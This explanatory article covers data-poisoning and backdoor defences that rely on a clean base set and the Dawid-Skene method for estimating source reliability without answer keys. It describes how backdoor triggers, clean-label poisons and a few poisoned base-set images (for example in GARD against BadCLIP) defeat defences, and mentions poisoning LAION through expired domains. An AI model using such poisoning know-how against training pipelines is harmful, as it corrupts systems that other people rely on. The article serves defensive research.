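# Finding clean training data by estimating source reliability from agreement

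## What is a clean base set, and how clean must it be?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of a machine-learning model's training samples, or inserts new ones, so that the trained model does what the attacker wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known attack of this kind to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Many of the defences developed since then need a base set, which is a small set of poison-free training samples to compare with the suspect data. Most of them assume that the defender has one.

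Comparing the sources of untrusted data with each other might be a way to find a base set inside it. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each source is from how often the sources agree, without using known answers. Whether such a method could find a base set depends first on how clean the set has to be.

### Poison in labels, in features, or in both

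A training sample for a classifier consists of features (the pixels of an image, the words of a text) and a label, the class it belongs to. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks by which part the attacker changes.

A label-only attack gives an image the wrong label without changing the image. Mislabeling images at random lowers the model's overall accuracy, but an attacker can also target particular classes. A feature-only attack keeps the correct label and changes the image, often too slightly for a person to notice, which produces a sample called a clean-label poison. Attacks that change both include the standard backdoor, in which the attacker adds a mark, called the trigger, to some training images and gives them a label of the attacker's choosing. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but assigns the attacker's class to nearly any input that contains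 the trigger.

NIST classifies attacks by their result instead. Availability poisoning degrades the whole model, and the usual accuracy figures tend to reveal it. Targeted and backdoor poisoning change the model's output on only a few inputs, so those figures can stay high. NIST also gives a realistic setting for clean-label poisoning, in which anyone can submit a file to a platform that collects malware, but anti-virus signatures supply the label. In their survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) judge most training-time defences largely ineffective against clean-label attacks, because the poisoned samples look statistically ordinary. These attacks are also hard to detect by having sources vote on labels, because the labels are correct.

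### Precision and yield

Two numbers describe how well a method selects a base set. Let C be all the clean samples in the training data and S the samples that the method selects. Then

precision = |S ∩ C| / |S|  and  yield = |S ∩ C| / |C|.

Precision is the share of selected samples that are clean, and yield is the share of all clean samples that are selected. If 5% of 50,000 images are poisoned, 47,500 are clean. A method that returns 1,000 of these images, 998 of them clean, has a precision of 99.8% and a yield of 2.1%. Picking 1,000 images at random would give a precision of about 95%, with about 50 poisoned images in the set, so 95% is the baseline to beat in this example.

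In ordinary outlier detection, the analyst wants to catch as many bad samples as possible and accepts some false alarms. Someone building a base set can instead ignore most of the data, including bad samples, as long as the samples they select are clean.

### Why there may be nothing to trust

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a defender who can personally collect and check a few hundred samples already has a way to get a clean base set. But they point out that CLIP, a widely used model that links images with text, was trained on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet, and that other developers buy data from vendors or crowdsourcing platforms. The defender may then not know any of the sources, meaning the parties or sites that supply data or labels.

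The threat is practical at that scale. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, by buying expired domains that the collection still linked to. That share is about 40,000 images. *P2P* (2025), which studies language models, assumes a defender who has no data for the task and must either download third-party datasets or outsource all the annotation. Guidance led by the US National Security Agency in May 2025, as summarised in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), treats curated datasets as well as crowdsourced ones as open to manipulation by untrusted third parties. The official text, hosted by the FBI's internet crime centre (IC3), lists the data supply chain among the risks from the planning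 stage onward.

There are substitutes for a clean base set. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) compares defences that use data held back from training, images from generative models, and images with altered brightness, each set equal in size to 5% of the training data. It treats the held-back data as the upper bound on what a defence can achieve, but a defender without a trusted source has no such data. Manual inspection does not solve this problem, since professional annotators missed over 86% of feature-only poison in tests by Zeng and colleagues. The remaining option is to select a base set from the contaminated data and accept that it may contain some poison.

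### Five defences with contaminated base sets

To measure how much harm that poison would do, Zeng and colleagues ran five well-known defences with a clean base set, then again with poisoned samples mixed in. Four of the tests used BadNets, a standard backdoor attack that changes both image and label, and the fifth used random label flipping. The models were small and the measurements are several years old, but they are still the usual reference.

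The frequency detector looks for poisoned images by examining their frequency spectra, where triggers can leave traces that the eye misses. It trains on base-set images as examples of clean data and on disturbed copies of them as examples of poisoned data. A triggered image in the base set therefore trains the detector to treat the trigger as clean.

MNTD classifies whole models as clean or backdoored. It trains many small "shadow" models on the base set, deliberately planting backdoors in some, and then trains a classifier to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones by their outputs. Poison in the base set puts backdoors in shadow models that are labeled clean. The measure here is AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one; guessing gives 50%.

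Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both repair a model that already has a backdoor. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign base-set images to that class when pasted onto them. It treats an unusually small pattern as the likely trigger, pastes it onto part of the base set while keeping the correct labels, and retrains the model on these images to weaken the link between the pattern and the class. I-BAU alternates between finding the change to base-set images that most misleads the model and training the model to withstand it. Both are evaluated by the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

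MW-Net addresses wrong labels during training. A small auxiliary network gives each training sample a weight based on the model's loss on it, and MW-Net tunes those weights until the model performs well on the base set. Wrong labels in the base set therefore skew the weights.

| Defence | Base set | Measure | Guessing or no defence | Clean base set | Contaminated base set | Benefit left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
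| Frequency detector | 100 images (CIFAR-10) | Poisoned samples caught, higher is better | 50% | 99.95% | 3.11% with 1 in 100 poisoned | none |
| MNTD | 1,000 images (MNIST) | AUC, higher is better | 50% | 99.92% | 62.78% with 10 in 1,000 | 26% |
| I-BAU | 1,000 images (GTSRB) | Attack success, lower is better | 97.4% | 12.58% | 81.82% with 8 in 1,000 | 18% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 images (GTSRB) | Attack success, lower is better | 97.4% | 18.83% | 62.67% with 30 in 1,000 | 44% |
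| MW-Net | 100 images (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy, higher is better | 69.99% | 91.18% | 81.84% with 20 in 100 | 56% |

The last column, calculated from Zeng and colleagues' figures, gives the improvement over guessing or no defence with a contaminated set as a share of the improvement with a clean set. A single bad image makes the frequency detector far worse than random deletion, which would catch half the poison.

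In the abstract of their August 2023 USENIX Security paper, Zeng and colleagues overstate the result in the table. They write that the five defences deteriorate dramatically with "less than 1%" of poisoned points in the base set. The poisoned share was below 1% only for I-BAU, at 0.8%. It was exactly 1% for the frequency detector and MNTD, 3% for Neural Cleanse and 20% for MW-Net. Han and colleagues still repeated the claim for all five defences in 2026.

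The difference matters most for MW-Net. Its training data had 20% of the labels flipped, so a base set with 20 wrong labels in 100 is about as dirty as a random sample of that data. With that base set, MW-Net still raised accuracy by almost 12 points over no defence. So a defender may get more than half the benefit against random label errors without any selection. Neural Cleanse tolerates less contamination, but it also kept a good part of its effect at a level that would have ruined I-BAU. Zeng and colleagues attribute this contrast to the number of base-set images that each method patches with a trigger for retraining. I-BAU patches fewer, so a handful of poisoned images can outweigh them.

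The results cover only one level of contamination per defence, on one dataset and against one attack, so they cannot show where the decline begins. At 1% contamination, Neural Cleanse might be nearly unaffected, or it might already lose about as much of its effectiveness as it did at 3%.

### Newer defences: one stricter, one more tolerant

*GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) measures how poisoned images in the clean set weaken a current defence. The method repairs backdoored CLIP models with 20,000 clean images, 20 from each of 1,000 classes. For each image, it finds the alteration that most changes the model's internal representation, then trains the model to represent the altered image as it had represented the clean one. This reduced the success rate of an attack named BadCLIP to 0.82%. Adding one triggered image with the attacker's label to the clean set raised the rate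 to 19.03%. Two such images raised it to 68.68%, five to 83.08% and twenty to 98.80%, which is about the same as with no defence.

Two images in 20,000 is 0.01%, a hundredth of the level at which MNTD failed. This percentage overstates the fragility somewhat, because all the poison went into the attacker's target class, where one image among 20 clean ones makes up nearly 5%. But in practice, triggered images with the attacker's label would also end up in that class. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 60% and 61%, so the defender would not have detected the poison with the usual test.

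The best evidence in the other direction comes from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), which presents a detector that flags inputs a trained model handles abnormally. The detector nudges the model's parameters many times, records how the loss changes on the new input and on each trusted sample, and averages the correlations between them. These correlations are weaker for inputs that carry an attack's trigger than for normal inputs. With a clean trusted set, the AUC was 0.984 (1 is perfect). It fell to 0.979 when 1% of the trusted set carried the same trigger as the attack, 0.971 at 2%, and 0.931 at 5%. Poison from a different attack made almost no difference, even at 5%.

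Averaging probably accounts for much of this tolerance, since one bad sample in a hundred has a limited effect on a mean. A variant that averages within each class and keeps only the highest class score started better, at 0.997, but fell further, to 0.878 at 5% contamination. Keenan and colleagues contaminated the reference samples for only one attack on one small image dataset, and the method also uses a second set of clean images when it varies the parameters. It screens inputs to a model in use but does not remove the backdoor. Still, the result shows that not all defences need an extremely pure base set.

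Most current work still assumes a clean set. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) detects over 99.5% of poisoned samples on average with 30 trusted images per class. It reconstructs the features of each suspect sample as a weighted average of trusted samples from its class, then looks for a shift that many of the residuals share. It also uses the trusted samples to set the detection threshold. Six of the eight detectors it is compared with need clean samples too. Han and colleagues instead drop the assumption that the set is pure, and use both clean samples and samples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned.

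Researchers who try to extract a clean base set from poisoned data count the poisoned samples that remain in it. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) selects the most credible 1% of each class and reports how many of the selected samples are poisoned, where zero is success. It describes the errors as minimal for most attacks, which is a weaker result than zero for every attack.

### What "100% precision" means as a probability

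Zeng and colleagues report that their own selection method reaches 100% precision under a wide range of attacks, meaning that none of the samples it chose were poisoned. That is a count for sets already selected, so predicting whether the next set will be clean requires a probability. Suppose that each selected sample has the same small chance e of being poisoned, independently of the others. A set of n samples is then entirely clean with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The table gives that probability for a few levels of precision.

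| Precision per sample | Chance that all of 100 are clean | Chance that all of 1,000 are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.995% | 99.5% | 95% |

At 99% precision, a set of 1,000 samples is almost never wholly clean. For a 95% chance that all n samples are clean, the error rate e must not exceed 1 − 0.95^(1/n), or about 0.051/n. That is about 5 errors in 10,000 for a set of 100 samples, about 5 in 100,000 for a set of 1,000, and between 2 and 3 in a million for a set of 20,000, the size that Wang and colleagues use.

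Confirming such a rate is even harder. If a selection of 1,000 samples contains no poison, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, which is sixty times the target. To establish a rate of 5 in 100,000 by testing, an infallible examiner would have to check roughly 58,000 selected samples and find no poison. That is more than the 50,000 images in the whole training set of CIFAR-10, the image collection used in much of this research.

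The calculation assumes that samples are independent. If errors cluster, for example because one bad source supplied a dozen of the selected images, then at the same average error rate more sets will be entirely clean and the rest will be much dirtier. The error rate can also be much higher if the defence tolerates some contamination. If a detector like that of Keenan and colleagues can tolerate 1% contamination in a trusted set of 2,500, or 25 poisoned samples, a 95% chance of staying within that limit requires an error rate of about 7 in 1,000. The same chance of having no poisoned samples at all requires a rate of 2 in 100,000, which is some 350 times stricter.

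### How large the set must be

Although a base set must meet these demands on precision, it can usually be small. Zeng and colleagues say that less than 1% of the training data is enough. According to Han and colleagues, the frequency detector and MW-Net assume 100 clean samples, while MNTD, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU assume 1,000. De-Pois uses much more, by default 20% of the data, or 10,000 images of CIFAR-10, and its accuracy falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks towards 0.5%. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) gives around 5% as the usual setting for defences that rely on clean data.

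These percentages understate how much the number of classes matters. Yang and colleagues allow thirty images per class, which is 300 images, or 0.6% of the data, for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has the same total number of images but a hundred classes, so the same allowance comes to 3,000 images, or 6%, and the permitted error rate per sample is a tenth as high.

A low yield is still acceptable. A method that needs 1,000 clean images out of 47,500 can discard 98 of every 100 clean ones and keep only those with the strongest evidence. The main danger of selecting so strictly is that the set may cover the classes unevenly. Yang and colleagues' method cannot rebuild a sample without trusted images of its class, and Han and colleagues found that the spread of verified clean samples over the classes mattered more than their number. Even so, leaving out a class can do less harm than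 including a poisoned image. When Wang and colleagues removed all 20 images of the attacker's target class from their set, attack success fell to 0.03% and clean accuracy dropped by one point. Adding one poisoned image to that class had raised attack success by 18 points.

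## How can reliability be estimated without known answers?

Several doctors may take the same patient's history and record different answers, and often nobody knows which record is right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates from the records alone. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which presents current software for Dawid and Skene's model, still uses anaesthetists' ratings of patients as an example. In newer applications, the raters are often language models. *SkillAggregation* (2024) and *AGORA* (2026) apply the method to verdicts from several language models acting as judges.

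One could calculate each source's error rate from the correct answers, or work out the answers by using known error rates to weight the sources' votes. Dawid and Skene had neither the answers nor the error rates, so their method starts with a guess at the answers, uses it to estimate the error rates, and then improves each estimate in turn using the other.

### The model and its two steps

Suppose m sources vote on n items, each of which has one true answer out of K possible answers. The class prior πₖ is the share of items whose true answer is k. Each source i has a confusion matrix, a K × K table whose entry θᵢ(k, l) is the probability that the source votes l when the true answer is k. The matrix records bias as well as accuracy. For example, a cautious doctor may rarely miss an illness but often report one that is absent.

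The model also assumes conditional independence, which means that, given the true answer, one source's vote provides no information about another's. If source 1 gets an item wrong, source 2 is no more likely to get it wrong too. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption and concedes that it simplifies reality.

Write xᵢⱼ for the vote of source i on item j. The probability of the whole table of votes, called the likelihood, is then

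L = ∏ⱼ Σₖ πₖ ∏ᵢ θᵢ(k, xᵢⱼ).

The inner product multiplies the sources' probabilities, which is valid if the sources are independent. The sum covers every possible true answer because the correct one is unknown. If a source did not vote on an item, it is left out of the product for that item. According to the manual for the statistical language Stan, Dawid and Skene derived the same expression in 1979.

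The best estimates are the values of π and θ that make L as large as possible. No formula gives them directly, so Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximisation (EM). The E-step takes the current error rates as correct and computes the probability that item j has the true answer k:

qⱼ(k) = πₖ ∏ᵢ θᵢ(k, xᵢⱼ) / Σₕ πₕ ∏ᵢ θᵢ(h, xᵢⱼ).

The M-step takes these probabilities as correct and recomputes the error rates:

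θᵢ(k, l) = Σⱼ qⱼ(k) [xᵢⱼ = l] / Σⱼ qⱼ(k)  and  πₖ = (1/n) Σⱼ qⱼ(k),

where the bracket is 1 if source i voted l on item j and 0 otherwise. This is the count one would make with an answer key, except that an item with a 70% chance of being a "yes" counts as seven tenths of a "yes" and three tenths of a "no".

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example showing that the E-step can overrule a majority. Answer 1 is correct for 20% of items and answer 2 for 80%. Two annotators vote for answer 1 and a third votes for answer 2. The first two are fairly weak, since they vote for answer 1 on 40% and 30% of the items where answer 2 is correct. The third votes for answer 2 on only 10% of the items where answer 1 is correct. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.00975 for answer 1 and 0.0768 for answer 2, so answer 1 has an 11% chance of being right. The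 prior accounts for only part of this, because the chance would still be only 34% if both answers were equally common.

### One round by hand

Take three sources that each vote yes or no on 200 items. The counts below are an illustration.

| Votes | Items with a "yes" majority | Items with a "no" majority | Chance that the majority is right, first E-step | Same chance, final estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
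| All three agree | 51 | 51 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Source 3 dissents | 23 | 23 | 93.2% | 93.9% |
| Source 2 dissents | 15 | 15 | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| Source 1 dissents | 11 | 11 | 70.1% | 50.9% |

The first guess labels each item by majority vote, which gives 100 "yes" items and 100 "no" items. Of the 100 "yes" items, source 1 voted yes on 89, source 2 on 85 and source 3 on 77. The sources voted no on the same numbers of "no" items, so the first M-step sets their reliabilities to 0.89, 0.85 and 0.77 and the class prior to one half.

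The E-step computes the probability that each item's true answer is "yes". Suppose source 1 votes "no" on an item and the others vote "yes". If the truth is "yes", these votes have probability 0.11 × 0.85 × 0.77 = 0.072. If it is "no", they have probability 0.89 × 0.15 × 0.23 = 0.031. With equal priors, the probability of "yes" is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.031), or about 70%. The same calculation for the other rows gives the fourth column of the table.

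The next M-step recounts source 1's correct votes, weighting them by these probabilities. Out of the equivalent of 100 "yes" items, source 1 gets 51 × 0.994 + 23 × 0.932 + 15 × 0.827 + 11 × 0.299 = 87.8 right. Its estimated reliability becomes 0.878, and the estimates for the other two sources drop to 0.824 and 0.724. Three more rounds bring the estimates to 0.884, 0.812 and 0.704. They then slowly approach 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the reliabilities used to construct the table, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the algorithm as "slow but sure".

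The majority answer stays ahead on every item throughout EM, but EM also estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. Majority vote treats a two-to-one decision the same whether source 1 or source 3 dissents. By the end, EM gives the majority only slightly better than even odds when source 1 dissents. For someone who wants to keep only the safest items, these estimates are more useful than the vote alone.

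### Why agreement carries information about accuracy

EM reaches the right reliabilities here because the rates at which pairs of sources agree already determine them. To see this, write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and suppose that source i is correct with probability pᵢ whichever answer is true. Multiply its vote by the true answer. The result is +1 when the source is correct and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is

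sᵢ = pᵢ − (1 − pᵢ) = 2pᵢ − 1.

A perfect source has s = 1, a guesser has s = 0 and a source that is always wrong has s = −1.

Next, multiply the votes of sources 1 and 2 by each other. This gives +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average is 2a₁₂ − 1, where a₁₂ is their agreement rate. It also equals the product of (vote 1 × truth) and (vote 2 × truth), because the truth squared is always 1. If the sources err independently, the average of that product is the product of the averages:

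2a₁₂ − 1 = s₁s₂.

The left side needs no answer key. In the table above, sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, sources 1 and 3 on 66%, and sources 2 and 3 on 62%. The three products are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve source 1 and dividing by the one that does not leaves

s₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So s₁ is 0.8 and p₁ is 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives s₂ = 0.6 and s₃ = 0.4, which correspond to reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7.

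Two sources would not be enough. An agreement rate of 74% fits reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, in either order, or about 0.85 for both. Three sources give three equations for three unknowns, which leaves no equation to test the assumption of independence. A fourth source gives six equations for four unknowns, so one can test the assumption by checking, for instance, whether the measured values satisfy s₁s₂ × s₃s₄ = s₁s₃ × s₂s₄.

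Agreement rates are measured on a finite number of items, and the division magnifies their errors. With 200 items and the reliabilities above, the standard error of the estimate for source 1 is about 0.056, compared with 0.021 with an answer key. Working without the key therefore reduces precision as much as discarding six of every seven items. The estimate fails if sources 2 and 3 are near guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, therefore estimate each source's reliability using the pair of other sources with the strongest agreement signal. They also extend the formula to K answers by assuming that a source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, so the chance level becomes 1/K instead of ½.

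Raw agreement does not measure accuracy. As Passonneau and Carpenter point out, two annotators who are always wrong on a yes/no question agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance agreement, can make accurate sources look unreliable when one answer dominates. Suppose that 95% of true answers are "yes" and two independent sources are each 90% accurate on both answers. They agree on 82% of items, against 76% expected by chance, so kappa is only 0.25 out of a maximum of 1. (Passonneau and Carpenter put it slightly below zero, but they assume that the sources agree on 90% of items and vote yes on 95%, which independent sources of this accuracy would not do.) The imbalance does not affect the product rule, since 2 × 0.82 − 1 is 0.64, the square of 0.8, and 0.8 is 2 × 0.9 − 1.

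### When errors depend on the answer

The product rule assumes that a source is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. Suppose 95% of the true answers are yes, and two sources vote yes on every item. Their agreement rate is 100%, so the rule estimates that both are perfectly accurate, even though their votes don't depend on the items.

The full confusion matrix can handle a source that always votes yes. The source's rows for a true "yes" and a true "no" are identical, so its vote cancels out of the E-step. Agreement statistics can also account for such a source. Let dᵢ be the probability that source i votes yes when the truth is "yes", minus the probability that it votes yes when the truth is "no", and let π be the share of true "yes" items. With votes coded as 1 and 0, the covariance of two sources' votes, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is π(1 − π)d₁d₂.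 A source that always votes yes has d = 0, so its covariance with every other source is zero and its agreement with them doesn't count as evidence of reliability.

The general model leaves an extra unknown, since pairs of sources alone cannot separate π from the d values. Triples supply the missing equation. If we subtract each source's average vote from its votes and multiply the results for three sources, the product averages π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)d₁d₂d₃. Methods for the general model therefore usually work with three sources at a time, while pairs suffice when each source has a single reliability.

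Larger tables need far more data. The general model in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) has K(K − 1) free numbers per source for K classes, which is 2 for a yes/no question, 90 for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred. According to the paper, this model often overfits small datasets. The simplest version, the one-coin model, has one number per source regardless of the number of classes.

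### The mirror solution

Taking the square root of s₁² = 0.64 gave 0.8, but −0.8 is also a root. If every s changes sign, the product of any two stays the same. Reliabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 therefore predict the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. They also give the full table of votes the same likelihood, but they reverse every inferred answer. More items cannot show which solution is right, because both fit any number of items equally well.

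The votes alone can't determine which sources are better than chance and which are worse, so the estimate needs an outside assumption. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual choices: every source is at least as good as chance, the average source is, or one particular source is. The last assumes the least in one sense, because knowing whether one informative source is better or worse than chance determines the same for every source that tends to agree or disagree with it. But it requires knowing which source to trust. A few gold labels would also resolve the ambiguity.

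In *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, Gao and Zhou (2016) run the algorithm, compute the mean of the estimated reliabilities, and reverse all the estimates if that mean is at or below one half. This works only if the true mean exceeds one half by a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. With 50 sources and 30,000 items, the margin is about 0.005, so the sources need to be only slightly better than chance on average.

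Individual sources can be worse than chance without doing harm. On a yes/no question, a source that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, once the method has learned to reverse its votes. But Passonneau and Carpenter say that with too many adversarial annotators, the model cannot tell true answers from false ones, which is why others have built versions that are robust to adversaries.

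### Where EM gets stuck

Dempster, Laird and Rubin proved in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* that the likelihood never falls from one round of EM to the next. But it can stop rising before it reaches its highest point, because the Dawid-Skene likelihood has several peaks and flat spots. Where the algorithm ends up depends on the starting guess.

One flat spot occurs when every reliability in the yes/no example starts at 0.5. The E-step then gives every item even odds, and the M-step returns 0.5 for every source, so the estimates never change. *SkillAggregation* draws the starting accuracies at random between 0.5 and 1, which avoids this flat spot and favours the correct one of the two mirror solutions.

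A reliability estimate of exactly 1 causes a worse problem. Suppose source 1 in the table above had never dissented. The majority-vote start would give it a reliability of 1, the E-step would treat all its answers as certain, and the M-step would again estimate its reliability as 1. From then on, the other sources' votes would have no influence. Gao and Zhou prevent this by keeping every estimate between a small λ and 1 − λ. Passonneau and Carpenter add a fraction of a vote to every cell of the confusion matrices, which has a similar effect.

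The more general remedy is a better starting point, which agreement rates can provide. The values 2a − 1 for all pairs of sources form a square table. Every off-diagonal entry is a product sᵢsⱼ, so a single list of s values determines them all. Spectral methods recover such lists from the table's eigenvectors. The diagonal interferes with this because a source always agrees with itself, which makes the entry 1 instead of sᵢ². *Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions* (Jain and Oh, 2013) treats the corresponding entries in the general model as missing and fills them in from the rest.

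Zhang and colleagues avoid the diagonal by splitting the sources into three groups and treating the average vote of each group as one source. Statistics on pairs and triples of groups give each group's average confusion matrix and the class prior. Comparing a single source's votes with the average of a group it does not belong to then gives that source's own matrix. EM starts from these matrices. The mirror problem also arises here, with more than two answers to permute. To decide which recovered column belongs to which class, the method assumes that each group, on average, gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one.

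Zhang and colleagues tested the spectral start on five sets of labels from human crowd workers:

| Task | Items | Votes per item | Error, majority vote | Error, EM from majority vote | Error, EM from spectral start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 108 | 39 | 24.07% | 11.11% | 10.09% |
| Textual entailment | 800 | 10 | 10.31% | 7.12% | 7.12% |
| Document quality | 19,033 | 4.6 | 34.86% | 30.02% | 29.80% |
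| Dog breeds | 807 | 9.1 | 19.58% | 16.66% | 16.89% |
| Web search relevance | 2,665 | 5.8 | 26.93% | 15.74% | 15.86% |

EM beat majority vote on every task and more than halved the error on bird species. Starting EM from the spectral method instead of majority vote made little difference. The largest gain, on bird species, was about one item in 108, and on two tasks the majority-vote start did slightly better. The spectral method is useful mainly because it comes with a proof, and because a majority-vote start depends on how accurate the majority is.

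These error rates cover every item, including those with nearly tied votes, so they do not show how pure a selection of the most certain items would be.

### What the theory guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough sources and items, a single round of EM from the spectral start recovers every true answer with high probability. The number of sources has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of items. The required number of items grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, the inverse square of the rarest class's share, and the inverse thirteenth power of a quantity that measures how well the groups tell the classes apart. Halving that last quantity therefore multiplies the requirement by 8,192. Zhang and colleagues say that these constants might be improvable, but in their current form they are no guide to how much data one needs.

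Gao and Zhou's result for yes/no questions is easier to interpret. Their algorithm is EM with the limits λ and 1 − λ and a special start, and the share of wrong answers is at most

exp(−½ m × max(ν, D)),

where m is the number of sources and ν is the average of s² over them. D depends on the average reliability μ, after reversing the sources that are worse than chance, and is roughly (2μ − 1) ln(μ / (1 − μ)). When most sources are similar and good, D is the larger. When a few experts sit among many guessers, ν is, and it is then about equal to the share of experts. In both cases the error falls exponentially as sources are added.

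Gao and Zhou also prove that no method can do better than an exponential rate of this kind. But the exponents in their lower bounds are 12 and 16 times those in the upper bound, so the theorem does not determine how many sources a given error rate requires. With 50 sources, the theorem also requires about 25,000 items. The start fails if "yes" and "no" are equally common, because a source's share of "yes" votes is then unrelated to its accuracy. The pairwise formula still works in that case, as the balanced table above shows.

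With many sources, reliabilities can be estimated almost as precisely as if the answers were known. Gao and Zhou show that the estimate for a source with reliability p then has a variance close to p(1 − p)/n, which is what one would get by marking the source's n votes against an answer key. The lack of a key made the estimates much less precise with three sources, but it matters little with many because the other sources together determine nearly every answer.

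The Dawid-Skene method has the greatest advantage over majority vote when experts are scarce. If a few sources are always right and the rest guess, majority vote is accurate only when the number of experts is considerably larger than the square root of the number of sources. With 100 experts among 10,000 sources, majority vote would get about 16% of items wrong, while the Dawid-Skene method's error would be negligible, given enough items.

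Majority vote can also outperform the model. In Gao and Zhou's counterexample, half the sources are 80% accurate on common items and guess on rare ones, and the other half do the reverse. The model allows each source only one reliability, which it estimates from the common items, so it gives more weight on the rare items to the sources that are guessing. With a probability of at least 0.3, the resulting error is equivalent to getting an eighth of the rare items wrong, and adding sources does not fix this. Majority vote weights both halves equally, and its error falls exponentially as sources are added.

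*AGORA* finds a related limit for language-model judges. If the quality they are rating varies continuously but the Dawid-Skene model forces it into a fixed number of classes, the estimate has an error floor that more items cannot remove. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) reports that on ordinary crowdsourced data, most models of this kind do worse than majority vote when there are at least five votes per item and nearly all the workers are good. Yet four of the five datasets in the table above have more than five votes per item, and EM beat majority vote on all four. So the quality of the workers probably matters more than the number of votes, since there is little to gain from telling sources apart when all of them are good.

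### Truth discovery

Database researchers arrived at the same idea while trying to reconcile websites that give different birthplaces for a politician or different heights for Mount Everest. In *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), Li, Gao and colleagues state the common principle that a source is reliable if it often supplies true values, and a value is probably true if reliable sources supply it. Unlike someone who hires crowd workers, the analyst cannot decide who answers which question and has to take whatever the sources have published. The same is true of anyone who collects training data from the web.

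TruthFinder, an early method, rates each website by the average confidence in the facts it provides. Gao, Li and colleagues explain in *Towards Veracity Challenge in Big Data* that the basic confidence in a fact is one minus the probability that all the sites providing it are wrong. If ten sites rated 0.5 provide the same fact, its confidence is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. In a yes/no Dawid-Skene model, ten sources with a reliability of 0.5 would provide no evidence. The results differ because TruthFinder assumes that false values rarely coincide. Ten sites that each mistype a date are unlikely to make the same error, whereas people guessing on a yes/no question often agree on the wrong answer.

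CRH, introduced by Li, Li and colleagues in *Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability Estimation* (2014), handles numbers and categories together. It looks for the true values and source weights that minimise the total weighted distance between the sources' claims and the truth. A source's weight is the negative logarithm of its share of the total deviation. In the table of 200 items, the three sources disagree with the majority 22, 30 and 46 times, so their weights are 1.49, 1.18 and 0.76. Sources 2 and 3 together still outweigh source 1, so the procedure stops at the majority's answers.

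Li, Li and colleagues prefer to divide by the largest deviation instead of the sum, to separate the sources more sharply. The weights are then 0.74, 0.43 and 0, so source 1 wins every item on which it disagrees with both others. In the next round it has no deviations, and its weight becomes infinite. CRH chooses one answer per item in each round, whereas EM keeps the probabilities, and here a small change in the weighting lets one fairly good source determine every answer.

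For purely numerical data, the Gaussian Truth Model (GTM) gives each source a variance instead of a confusion matrix. It treats every claim as the true value plus random noise and gives more weight to sources with less noise. It again alternates between estimating the true values and estimating the quality of the sources.

Some users of these methods first discard the items on which all sources agree, since there is no conflict to resolve. Li, Gao and colleagues cite a report that this improves the results, but advise caution because those items affect the reliability estimates. Agreement on easy items is part of the evidence that the sources are reliable. In the table of 200 items, removing the 102 unanimous ones lowers the agreement rates to 47%, 31% and 22%, and the formula for s₁² then gives a negative number, which no set of reliabilities can produce.

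Most truth discovery methods also begin by trusting all sources equally, so their first guess is a majority vote or an average. Li, Gao and colleagues warn that this starting point suits only tasks where most sources are good. They cite a project that combined 18 systems for extracting facts from text, in which 62% of the true responses were each given by only one or two systems.

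## What would training-data sources have to agree about?

The Dawid-Skene method needs several votes on each item, but most training samples come from a single source. A website publishes a photograph with a caption, or a vendor delivers a file of labeled images, and no other source labels the same pictures. The method cannot estimate a source's accuracy from such data. Suppose a vendor labels 30% of its images "dog". Its labels may all be correct, with dogs in 30% of the images, or it may be attaching the label to 30% of the images at random. The vendor's labels are equally likely under both explanations, however many images there are.

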